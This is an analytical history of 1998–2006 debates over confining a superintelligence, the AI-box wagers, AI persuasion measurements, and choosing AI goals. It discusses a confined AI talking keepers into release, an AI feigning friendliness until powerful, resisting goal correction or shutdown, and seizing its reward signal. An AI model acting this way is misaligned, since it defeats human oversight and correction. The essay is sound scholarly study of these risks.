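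## Whether a confined machine could be both safe and useful, 1998 to 2002

In December 1998 Brian Atkins asked the Extropians list whether anyone had discussed the secure containment of a superintelligence. Many members seemed to think that it would escape whatever people did, but he found this far-fetched. If a superintelligence could be contained, people wouldn't have to police every programmer in the world, as Leitl later proposed, or get the machine's goals right at the first attempt. They could build it, confine it and decide afterwards what to do with it. The members who answered Atkins doubted that the containment would hold and that the people guarding the machine could be relied on.

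### Walls and guards

Billy Brown (1998) gave six reasons why containment would fail, three about technology and three about people. He couldn't think of an operating system that had never had a serious security problem. He argued that the software confining a superintelligence would have to be much more complex than any operating system, and that the superintelligence would be a better programmer than the people who wrote the software. Yudkowsky agreed, and recalled that Sun Microsystems had announced a flaw in Java, a language he described as designed solely for security.

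These are good reasons not to rely on software alone, but Atkins imagined stronger confinement. In his scenario, a corporation builds a captive superintelligence to ruin its rivals, keeps it in a physically secure room with no internet connection, and imposes very strict procedures on the staff. He thought this should work unless there was a "silly plot device" or a wild discovery in physics.

Sealing the machine in a room removes much of the technical doubt about confinement, though incidents in 2026 revived that doubt for less isolated systems. A much cleverer mind might still find a way out that nobody had foreseen. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously, and said that even if there was a 5% chance of everything going right, nobody should be desperate enough to bet the planet on it. His 5% was rhetorical, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unforeseen discovery. Such a discovery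 could also defeat any other safeguard, including well-designed goals.

Dan Fabulich (1998) thought it hardly mattered how secure the box was. The superintelligence would realise that it was in a box and that people could let it out, so it would only have to convince a few of them. "Eventually, it will succeed," he wrote. Brown's three reasons about people were similar. He thought the keepers, the courts or the public might each come to favour release.

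Fabulich's "eventually" is important because small risks add up over time. Suppose a keeper has only a one in 10,000 chance of giving in on any given day. Over thirty years, the chance of giving in at least once is about two in three. If two keepers both have to agree, and their failures are independent, the chance over thirty years falls to about one in 9,000. But the same machine would be talking to both, so whatever convinced one might well convince the other. Extra keepers are therefore much more useful if some never talk to the machine.

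Brown added that he had thought of all six objections in fifteen minutes, and asked what something vastly more intelligent would think of. The prison's builders could spend years preparing for all six, which partly weakens his argument, but the machine would need to find only one thing they had missed.

### What confinement would cost

Yudkowsky also argued that secure software would be slow. He wrote that Java ran ten times slower than C++, which lacked its protections, and guessed that security against a superintelligence might slow a program a thousandfold. In that case, he wrote, less scrupulous groups would have an AI ten years earlier. He seems to have assumed that computers doubled in speed every year, since a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. He expected the builders to lose a further factor of thousands or millions if they also had to give up spreading the work over a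 network.

This quantifies Vinge's argument that competition defeats safeguards, but the number applies to layers of protective software. Atkins's locked room wouldn't slow the processors inside it, although his corporation would still have to do without the network.

Six days later, in a discussion of limits on an AI's goals, Dan Clemmensen (1998) said he thought most researchers would be tempted to let their AI program itself, and the limits would fail if even one did. The same problem affects any voluntary safeguard, including confinement. A perfect prison protects people from the machine inside it, but somebody else may build another machine without one. Confinement would therefore still need a law requiring it and police to enforce the law, unless the first confined machine helped protect people from the others, which it could do only if it had some effect on the world.

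### The space heater

Brown raised this problem in his reply to Atkins's story about the corporation, asking what the owners would have the confined machine do. It might write programs that no human could understand, to run on computers outside the vault, or design machines that people would build without knowing how they worked. It might also give people advice on their social and economic problems, which they would then follow. In each case, the machine would change the outside world through the people who followed its instructions. Brown thought anything a true superintelligence sent out would be a trap.

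The argument has three steps:

1. A confined machine is safe only if it can't affect the world outside.
2. It is useful only if people do something differently because of what it tells them.
3. Whatever they do differently is an effect on the world outside.

A machine can't be both perfectly safe and useful. In October 2000 Fabulich wrote that giving an AI no means of communication would turn it into "a giant space heater", and that its owners might as well switch it off.

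The argument is valid, but it treats all effects alike. Suppose that people ask the machine one yes-or-no question and have decided beforehand what they will do in either case. Whatever the machine wants, it can only choose between two plans that people have written, so it can do no more harm than the worse of them. If people take *k* such answers before acting, the machine can choose among

2^*k*

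plans. That is about a thousand for ten answers and about a million for twenty. People can examine two plans carefully, but not a million, so they lose this protection gradually as they ask for more information.

Some longer answers are also safe to use because people can check them. Finding the factors of a very large number may take an extraordinary machine, but an ordinary computer can check them by multiplying them together. Brown's dilemma is real for his own examples, which nobody could check, and using a second machine to check the first would lead back to Turney's regress of monitors. A corporation that wanted to ruin its rivals would probably want designs its own engineers could not have produced, and it might stop checking them if checking took too long.

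Fabulich was replying to James Rogers, who believed people could deploy an AI in a controlled and fairly safe way. Rogers wanted to put hard limits on the AI's resources until protective technologies were ready. He thought even a constrained AI would be extraordinarily useful and could earn enough money to start moving people off the Earth. He hoped to be watching from a very safe distance before anyone released an unconstrained one.

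Fabulich answered that nobody could contain an AI "markedly smarter than we are", and he found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping one locked up permanently. That may be true, but Rogers was proposing to limit what the machine could think as well as what it could say. If the limits kept it only slightly more capable than its keepers, the keepers could check much more of its work. Brown had allowed for such a case, writing that people might get something useful from a machine that was "merely Transhuman". But its owners would have to resist giving it more computing power once it had proved profitable.

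### When to open the door

In June 2001, members of SL4 discussed what an effective jail for an AI would require. One described a superintelligence whose builders had tried to make it Friendly but couldn't be sure they had succeeded. A visitor without a key would go in and talk to it for thirty minutes. Another member replied that keeping the machine in would be easy if the goal was never to let it out, but that people also had to be able to release it. He asked when they would do that.

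He thought the pressure for release would come from people who had benefited from the machine and wanted more of its help. The machine wouldn't need uncanny power over human minds, or even to ask for release. If he was right, safety and usefulness conflict in a second way, because each good answer, even a harmless one, makes the machine more popular and its confinement harder to defend. He concluded that people should build a Friendly machine in the first place, since no jail could hold a superintelligence for long if enough people wanted to talk to it.

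Confinement could still be useful as a test. In 1998 Hanson suggested creating many AIs, watching how they treated one another in contained environments, and repeatedly selecting those that behaved morally. People would release only the ones whose good behaviour seemed stable. Brown replied that even a mildly superhuman AI would work out what was going on and fool the testers. Hanson himself worried that competition in the wider world would reshape the AIs after their release. He expected them to stay moral only if most other creatures were moral too and rewarded them for it.

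Others hoped that the AI could persuade its keepers that it was Friendly. This is a very poor test, because an unfriendly AI would try to persuade them too. Suppose the keepers think there is a 50% chance that the AI is Friendly. If a Friendly AI would convince them 95% of the time and an unfriendly one 90% of the time, its success should raise their estimate only to about 51%. To learn much more, they would need evidence that an unfriendly AI would find harder to produce, such as an understanding of how its goals work.

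By November 2000 Atkins was working with people who wanted to rely on design. He told the Extropians list that the project expected to reduce the risks as its members understood the technology better. He wrote that the project had no current plans for an "off switch", although one might become more feasible.

### The AI-box wagers

Some people remained sure that nothing a machine said could make them release it. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a July 2002 post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2002) said he had been testing this claim with bets. In a private text chat, he played a confined AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who decided whether to let it out. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything, but had to keep talking for at least two hours. If the AI was still confined at the end, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10.

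Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and let the AI out. David McFadzean did the same in July, in a game with a $20 stake. Yudkowsky said the game with McFadzean lasted about four hours. The gatekeeper had to listen for two hours, but the AI could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing.

Michael Wiik called the experiment ridiculous and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper had the final say on whether anyone had broken the rules. The AI won only if the gatekeeper sent a public message admitting they had released it, which protects the result against simple cheating.

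Colin Hales argued that a confined AI could never understand its jailer well enough to talk its way out, because no mind could learn so much in a "sensory vacuum". Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but pointed out that people might train an AI with access to the outside world and confine it later. Language models have since learned a great deal about people from recorded text, so a machine doesn't need to have been free to understand its jailer.

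Both players had agreed to reveal only the result. When Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he didn't want readers to decide that, unlike the gatekeeper, they would not have been convinced. He later wrote that he had used no special trick.

He played three more games after people began offering him much larger stakes, in some cases thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

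### How much the wagers prove

Russell and McFadzean were both confident that they would hold out, and both were wrong. This is good evidence against the claim that Yudkowsky set out to test, and anyone equally confident should be less so, even without knowing what was said. When a member wanted to try the experiment as a role-playing game, Yudkowsky replied that a game should give each side a fair chance, whereas in the experiment it would have been "a fair answer" if the AI had no chance at all.

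We can't infer from the wagers how often a keeper would fail. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they were volunteers, not a random sample, and Yudkowsky thought that the people who offered him large stakes were mostly curious and not sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them.

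Finney was impressed, and would not have believed that people with a firm commitment could change their minds in two hours. But he wondered how firm the gatekeepers' commitment had been, why they wanted to keep the AI in the box, and what they imagined would happen if they let it out. He suggested that before the game, other people should question each gatekeeper in public and offer reasons for refusing to let the AI out. This would have made the results much more informative, because readers could have judged the gatekeeper's resolve without seeing the secret conversation. Yudkowsky said he would propose the public questioning next time.

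Finney also thought that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. This is the main reason to take the wagers seriously, since a person with no superhuman abilities won with only a few hours to talk. The gatekeeper's task was also easier than a real keeper's because a real prison would have to hold for years, and the machine might get out without anyone's consent.

On the other hand, a gatekeeper who gave in lost $10 or $20 and perhaps some pride, while someone guarding a real machine might be risking everyone's life. The people running a real prison could also train the guards, dismiss any who wavered, and require several to agree before letting the machine out. Without a transcript, nobody can tell whether what persuaded Russell and McFadzean would have persuaded a real guard. Secrecy made sense if Yudkowsky wanted to shake people's confidence, but it also prevented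 anyone from using the games to design a better prison.

### Measurements of AI persuasion

Researchers can now test machines instead of people pretending to be machines. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those from chats about a neutral topic.

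The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers increased it by less than 7 pence.

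This is much better evidence than the wagers were that a machine can outdo skilled people at changing minds in a text chat, and none of these machines was a superintelligence. But the participants had nothing to guard. They had not resolved to refuse, nobody had warned them that their partner might be dangerous, and they lost nothing by agreeing. Only 48% of those who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. An average shift of 13 points on a policy question is weak evidence about whether a trained keeper would take a single forbidden action. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI might influence its auditors, but they did not test this.

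In a test that does bear on confinement, they slowed the AI down until it took about a minute and a half over each message, and limited its messages to roughly the length of a debater's. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A narrow channel may therefore remove much of a machine's advantage, though the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. At that speed, it would also need about eight minutes to send what it had written in under a second without the restrictions. And the restrictions limit only what a machine can say, so a superintelligence like Vinge's captive could use the pauses to think.

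The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months. Fading would not help if a keeper could release the machine immediately, because nobody could undo the release later. A required long wait between the last conversation and any decision might help, although the study does not show whether days would be enough or whether it would take months. The keepers would have to do without the machine's advice during that time, since every new conversation would restart the wait.

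## From controlling the machine to choosing its goals, 2001 to 2006

People who doubted that they could confine a superintelligence, or police everyone who might build one, could still ask what goals it should have. In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's roughly 280-page work on that question. Over the next five years, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hibbard argued less about confinement and policing than about which goals to give a machine, how to instill them, and who should choose them.

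### Against the adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky thought most plans for controlling an AI treated it like a captive human who would rebel given the chance. He wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," but the planners added many safeguards against things a machine would do only after its goals had gone wrong.

Yudkowsky also had a technical objection. A seed AI rewrites its own code, so it will eventually examine every restraint its programmers put there. If a restraint interferes with the AI's goals, the AI has a reason to leave it out of the next version. He concluded that a feature would last only if the AI would put it back after someone deleted it.

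This counts against restraints more than against goals, because an AI has no reason to delete a goal that it is pursuing. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI that would treat its own code as evidence of what its programmers had thought. He claimed that writing a craving for ice cream into the source code would work no better than suggesting one at the console, which is true only of that kind of AI. In February 2002 he told Zero Powers that he feared a simpler machine's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even where people would find them stupid or wrong.

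Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, as long as the AI agreed to them. The most ambitious was a "flight recorder", which would log every input to the AI so precisely that people could reconstruct its exact state at any past moment. People could always go back and look for the moment when an AI decided to hide its thoughts, so the AI would have to defeat every mind-reading tool they might later invent. He expected the recorder to be too expensive for most projects. In a cheaper version, the AI would help its programmers build a readable log of its thoughts on storage it could not alter.

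He argued that an AI would agree to this. If programmers asked a young AI about another AI that was new and untested, it would presumably recommend precautions. An AI without the human bias in favour of oneself should recommend the same precautions for itself. This seems right for an AI that is still Friendly when they ask. But the log is useful because it keeps working if the AI later changes its mind, and Yudkowsky expected an AI whose goals had gone wrong to feign Friendliness until it was superintelligent. So he was proposing to control an AI's future versions with the consent of the present one, although he told programmers to stop thinking about "controlling" an AI.

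### Goals that may be mistaken

His most important proposal was about how an AI should regard its own goals. Suppose an AI has three goals, and its programmers try to delete the third after realising it was a mistake. The AI predicts that if they succeed, its future self will pursue only the first two. That future is worse by the standard of its current goals, so it resists. Explaining that the third goal was a mistake wouldn't help, because doing what the programmers meant isn't one of the AI's goals.

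Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself. The AI would try to achieve Friendliness, and its current goals would be its best description so far of what Friendliness is. It would treat a programmer's statement as evidence about whether that description was right.

He illustrated this with an AI that thinks an action is 90% likely to be Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and sorts them by whether the action is Friendly and what the programmer says about it:

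| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer objects, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the action is Friendly in nine of them, so its confidence that the action is Friendly falls from 90% to 0.1%. If the programmer approves, its confidence rises to 99.86%. An AI that reasons like this has a good reason to ask before doing anything drastic. It also has no reason to stop people from correcting it, because it would then lose information about its goal.

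The result depends on how much the AI trusts its programmers. In the table, they object to only one in 10,000 Friendly actions. Suppose the AI later becomes 99.99% sure that an action is Friendly, and has seen its programmers object to one in a hundred Friendly actions. If they object to this one, it will still be about 99% sure that they are mistaken, and will probably go ahead. Yudkowsky accepted something like this. He wrote that a grown-up Friendly AI would give its programmers' moral views no more weight than anyone else's. His mechanism therefore lets people correct a young AI, but they have to finish before it grows up.

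It also matters what the AI is uncertain about. If it takes "Friendly" to mean whatever makes a programmer type approval, it can better meet that definition by seizing the keyboard than by behaving well. Yudkowsky warned that a careless design would turn the goals into "mere proxies" for the signals that adjust them. He also admitted that his approach involved circular reasoning, because the AI would believe that its programmers knew about Friendliness largely because they had told it so.

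Zero Powers was not persuaded that anyone could impose friendliness on a superior. He argued that genes had shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans now have sex without having children. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had instructed people to do certain things without "telling us why", whereas he planned to give the AI the reasons as well. But learning why human drives evolved hasn't made people adopt spreading their genes as a goal. Reasons help only if the AI already cares about what its programmers were trying to do, and Yudkowsky's design was supposed to make it care.

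In June 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in his *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result. He thought some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held.

### What designers can still decide

Bostrom gave a shorter argument for starting with goals in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It runs roughly as follows:

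1. The first superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and could invent new technologies, so it might well have no rival.
2. If it had no rival, it could defeat any attempt to stop it from achieving its top goal, by killing people, changing their minds or blocking what they did.
3. Its designers choose that goal before it has any of this power.
4. So they should take the greatest care over the choice, because it may be the last one that anybody can make.

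Like Yudkowsky's advice to overdesign, this argument assumes only that a superintelligence might be unstoppable. People who rely on controlling the machine need to be confident that they can stop it, which is a much stronger claim. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's AI-box wagers as preliminary evidence that even a machine with only a text connection might persuade someone to release it.

Bostrom thought that a machine with a friendly top goal would also keep that goal, since a machine that cares about people will want to go on caring about them. He restricted the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and thought it was a good reason to build that kind. But a machine would keep a bad goal for the same reason. He imagined a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and resists with all its might any attempt to change that goal.

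Bostrom wanted goals that would not change, and Yudkowsky wanted goals that people could correct. A machine can have both if its fixed goal is to do what people really intend, since its detailed aims can then improve without changing that goal. Bostrom similarly suggested asking the superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they were more intelligent and had thought about it for a very long time. People would have to be sure that the machine's goals included answering truthfully, as they would with Good's suggestion of asking the machine to solve ethics.

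Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom argued against delay because a superintelligence could protect people from advanced nanotechnology. If each technology brings a 20% risk of disaster, building the superintelligence first carries only its own 20% risk, while developing nanotechnology first carries both risks, or 36% in total. He concluded that people should build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

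The calculation assumes that a superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever people built it. If the risk were 50% today but only 20% after some decades of work on its goals, waiting would be safer even if nanotechnology arrived in the meantime, because the total risk would be 36% instead of 50%. Bostrom's advice to take care may therefore conflict with his advice to move quickly, and he did not estimate how much care people would have time for.

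### Happiness and smiling faces

Hibbard proposed human happiness as the goal. He favoured reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earns it a reward. In a 2001 paper he suggested training a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using its output as the reward for a much more powerful learner. He later explained that he had looked for an alternative to Asimov's laws because he thought nobody could resolve their ambiguities. He preferred to give a machine safe motives instead of constraining it with rules.

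This made him an ally of Yudkowsky against those who wanted to confine AI, but the two disagreed about almost everything else. In a passage that Durant Schoon quoted in May 2003, Hibbard criticised the Singularity Institute for wanting to control an AI's thoughts. He thought designers should make sure its reasoning was accurate and otherwise rely on its values for safety. He wanted its teachers to be well-adjusted people, screened the way governments screen those who control major weapons.

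Two weeks later Yudkowsky said that a machine with Hibbard's reward might give everyone a drug that made them look blissful, or fill space with "quintillions" of tiny smiling mannequins. The drug would make people happy without giving them good lives. The mannequins would be worse, because nobody would be happy. Yudkowsky added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

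They returned to the subject in June 2006, when Hibbard saw a draft paper in which Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 proposal as an example of failure. The example now involved microscopic smiley faces instead of mannequins. Hibbard complained that it was inconsistent, because it described a machine smart enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. He told a possibly apocryphal story about an army project to train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to detect cloudy days instead. It could tell the pictures apart, but it couldn't learn from them which difference the researchers cared about.

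In his own example, trainers show an AI three human smiles as good examples, and some dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad ones. The AI grows into a superintelligence and meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories. The rule "human smiles are good" fits all the training examples, but so does "anything shaped like a smile is good". Logically, the training examples rule out none of the 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort the new things into good and bad. Which one the AI uses depends on how it learns, and it could be brilliant at telling a smiley face from a human smile and still count both as good.

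Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on agreeing about how to classify things, and that they are almost unanimous about what counts as a human. He thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already changed his design along these lines, rejecting his earlier plan to fix in advance how the machine would recognize happiness. He wanted it to keep learning from people what happiness was.

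Hibbard was right that intelligence helps here. A machine that understands people well enough to outwit them will know that nobody regards a smiley face as a person, but it is hard to make the machine act on that knowledge. If its reward comes from signs of agreement, it can produce the signs itself. Yudkowsky suggested that it might fill space with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard needed the reward to depend on what people really think, regardless of the signals the machine receives. Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in 2001, between Friendliness and the AI's current description of it, but neither man knew how to build it into a machine.

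A machine that keeps learning from people gives them more chances to notice a mistake while they can still correct it. This helps most if the machine becomes more capable slowly, because it might then spend years too weak to fake anyone's agreement.

Hibbard offered further protections. The machine would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness over people, so that it gained nothing just by changing their number, and it would give extra weight to unhappiness. Each protection solves one problem but can create another. For example, a machine that counts death as the worst possible misery has a very strong reason to keep people alive, including someone who wants to refuse treatment. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs. He had a point, since none of the protections would help if the machine had learned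 the wrong idea of a person. But somebody would still have to settle such details for a machine that had learned the right idea.

### Who would choose

Hibbard's main complaint about the Singularity Institute was political. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argued that the most powerful AIs would belong to wealthy organisations, whatever the researchers who invented them wanted. Companies would build machines that valued profit, and governments would build ones that valued political and military power. The institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so an organisation could follow the guidelines and define the words to suit itself. The guidelines also set no rigorous standards for the values that would guide an AI before it was intelligent enough to work out what Friendliness meant.

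Yudkowsky replied the next day that his theory was "confessedly incomplete" and that he was working on the gaps. He denied that there was anything to fight over. Few people want to destroy the world, he argued, so the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. People who fought over an AI's values without knowing how to instill them were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to give it a set that fairly represents humanity.

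This is persuasive while nobody knows how to give a machine any particular values. A company that tries to build an AI devoted to its profits and gets one devoted to paperclips has gained nothing. But Yudkowsky hoped to find a method that worked, and then the choice of values would matter a great deal. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the skill of giving a machine values would use it for something "so small and mean". But a researcher's employer might be less high-minded, and could use a published method without that skill. Bostrom also listed the danger that developers would build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever had paid for it.

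On 26 May 2003 Hibbard described three policies governments could adopt towards AI: ban it, as Joy had wanted; allow it without regulation, as the Singularity Institute preferred; or allow it and regulate it. Like Vinge and Moravec, he thought a ban would fail. He put the chance that unregulated AI would be unsafe at close to 100%, because powerful institutions would compromise on safety even for mildly selfish reasons. He also expected the public to demand action as soon as machines began to surprise them, because they had seen so many films about dangerous robots.

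He had answers to the usual objections. Officials wouldn't have to work out a strange design for themselves, since its designers would have to convince them that it was safe. Secret projects might ignore the rules, but the need to hide their computers and staff would slow them down, while a government project could have a budget that no outlaw could match. If safe AIs eventually designed machines too complex for any official to understand, other safe AIs could check the designs. (This is Turney's regress again, and it ends only if people can be sure about the first safe AI.)

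Regulation would take time, and Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a superintelligence, partly because machines would need a lot of experience to acquire good judgement. Goertzel had observed that much of what the Singularity Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff, which would leave no time for regulation. Hibbard agreed that timing mattered, and said regulating the research of 2003 would be counterproductive.

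### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said every supporter of AI regulation so far had failed to do this.

Hibbard wrote a draft within three days. It required any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10^15, about 25 times the speed of the huge Japanese computer he gave as an example of where AI would first appear. Weather models and other programs that don't learn would be exempt, and harmless learning programs could apply for exemptions.

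He described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, could build learning machines above the limit. Few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could require every powerful chip to detect when it was part of a large cluster and stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people, and people can be bribed or fall out with one another. Treaties would extend the system abroad. Under the looser one, private projects could also get licences, with inspectors embedded in their design teams.

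Hibbard thought governments would have to enforce this limit only until a safe superintelligence existed. He admitted that somebody might build an AI with far less computing power than he expected, and that Goertzel's Novamente, for example, might reach human-level intelligence at 10^11 operations per second. The limit would also be outdated by now, since a single processor of the kind that companies use to train AI can exceed 10^15 operations per second.

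He had met half of the challenge by proposing a specific rule and explaining how police and inspectors might enforce it. Yudkowsky replied that the drug and the mannequins would satisfy the rule perfectly. If Yudkowsky was right, the law would require every powerful AI to have a fatal flaw and forbid anyone from building one with better goals.

But this objection applies to the reward that Hibbard wanted to make compulsory. The chips, licences and inspectors would work equally well for enforcing another goal, or a ban on building such a machine until researchers know which goal is safe. An official can limit computing power without understanding Friendliness. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of rule for a separate reason. He thought that slowing AI down would leave people exposed to nanotechnology for longer and give outlaws the lead.

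He also doubted that officials could judge a design. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do it anyway, and those who don't will produce something that merely looks right. He argued that a review board would help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board, and that it would hinder all the others. This overlooks projects whose leaders are competent but in a hurry, which a board might usefully delay even if it understood less than they did.

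Yudkowsky's distrust went beyond technical matters. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote on the same day as Hibbard's draft, arguing that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people and compared it to his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Choosing a superintelligence's goals is only partly an engineering question. Voters can be wrong about the engineering, but a small team that gets it right has no special authority on the rest.

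### Careful and fast projects

In April 2004 an SL4 member asked whether anyone could control a successful AI project. J. Andrew Rogers replied that there was a strong theoretical argument against controlling a sufficiently intelligent AI, but that competition would defeat its owners even if they set this argument aside.

An AI earns its owner nothing unless the owner uses it, and a stronger one earns more. Using it attracts competitors, who can build or steal the same technology cheaply. Owners who hold their AI back for safety will eventually fall behind a more aggressive competitor. If they instead strengthen it as fast as possible, they will stay ahead but soon lose control of it. Rogers expected the average outcome to be almost the same in both cases.

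As an invented example, suppose a careful project doubles its AI's ability every year. A rival that starts with an eighth of that ability but doubles it every six months catches up in three years. The careful project has to be well over three years ahead for its caution to make much difference.

Rogers's argument is weaker if the technology is expensive and hard to steal, or if governments can stop the rival, as Hibbard hoped. Rogers also treats every loss of control as equally bad. If the careful project spends its three years getting its AI's goals right, losing control of that machine would be much less frightening than losing control of the rival's. So if Rogers was right that control can't last, people have more reason to care about what goals the machine will have when control ends.

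Competition would then penalize projects for spending time on goals. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected this penalty to be small, because he thought making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as much programming time as the rest of the AI. But he expected the penalty to grow as computers became powerful enough for people to breed an AI without understanding it. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. By 2003 he was calling a working theory of Friendly AI "very hard" to find, which suggests that his original estimate was too low.

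### Collective volition

If nobody can be trusted to choose the goals, perhaps a machine could work out what everyone would choose. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this, called collective volition. He explained to Hibbard in 2006 that trainers who show an AI examples of what they want might have chosen different examples if they had known more or thought faster. He reasoned that the AI should therefore try to predict what they would have wanted in that case, and do the same for humanity as a whole.

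*Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) described the theory's plan for a "really powerful optimization process", with no consciousness, to predict humanity's extrapolated wishes. If the predictions converged on an answer, a superintelligence could adopt it as its values. If they didn't, the process would not create any superintelligent minds.

Hibbard considered this an improvement on the old guidelines, since it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he doubted that the predictions would converge, because a prediction gives a range of possible futures and people might want different things in each. He might have added that people with opposed religions or politics may go on disagreeing however much they learn. The proposal doesn't need them to agree on everything, though. Nearly everyone would presumably still object to human extinction after more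 thought. A machine that acted only on such widely shared wishes would do much less, but might do it safely.

Hibbard was more convincing about what would happen after a failure. If the process ended without creating a superintelligence, Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense could still create one by another method, and Hibbard thought each of them was more likely than the Singularity Institute to succeed first. Even if the institute succeeded first, he expected the US government to take over its project. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard wrote that the government took control of Davida's work and threatened him with prison if he publicised it.

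Hibbard also used Yudkowsky's favourite objection against him. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that a machine could learn what people want from their smiles, but his new proposal described a system that would recognise human screams and respond to them. He did not explain why this system would understand screams correctly when Hibbard's machine would misunderstand smiles. The criticism is fair, because a process that predicts what people would want has to learn what a person is and what counts as wanting something.

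Hibbard's mathematical objection was weaker. The Singularity Institute hoped to prove that an AI's main goal would stay the same as the AI rewrote itself. He cited Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements that can't be proved within it. But mathematicians often prove things about particular programs, and the theorem doesn't show that the claim about the AI's goal is unprovable. A more serious problem is that such a proof would show only that the goal stays the same, and the goal might have been wrong from the start.

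### One successful act of control

In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute intended to build an AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone would enforce a friendly design except through government.

Yudkowsky's earlier writing suggests that he would have answered with something close to the first option. In 2001 he advised people to pick the technology they favoured and speed it up, and he expected a Friendly AI to decide to acquire the power it needed. The AI itself would then deal with any dangerous rivals.

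After the launch, nobody can stop the machine against its own inclination, so choosing its goals replaces control. Before the launch, people have to give the machine the goals they intended, find out if they have failed even if the machine is pretending, and do both before somebody else launches a worse one. If they have an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of these three tasks, their overall chance is about 51%. The first two require control over a program that is still weaker than its makers, and the third requires either a long lead or some control over other people.

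This is still a different task from guarding a prison, because a machine with good and stable goals needs no guard. Yudkowsky also hoped to make the task easier by building an AI that could recognise its makers' mistakes. The makers could then get many details wrong, as long as the AI had the right idea of what a mistake was. But they would have to get that idea right at the first attempt, and he listed "zero nonrecoverable errors" among the assumptions a careful designer should work to.

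Hibbard wanted a superintelligence to keep learning from people indefinitely, rather than calculate their wishes once. People would then have a lasting influence over it, because it would have to notice when it was making them miserable. They still wouldn't control it. If they ordered it to switch itself off, and it predicted they would be happier in the long run if it kept running, its reward would give it a reason to refuse.

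## The same questions after 2014, when there were systems to test

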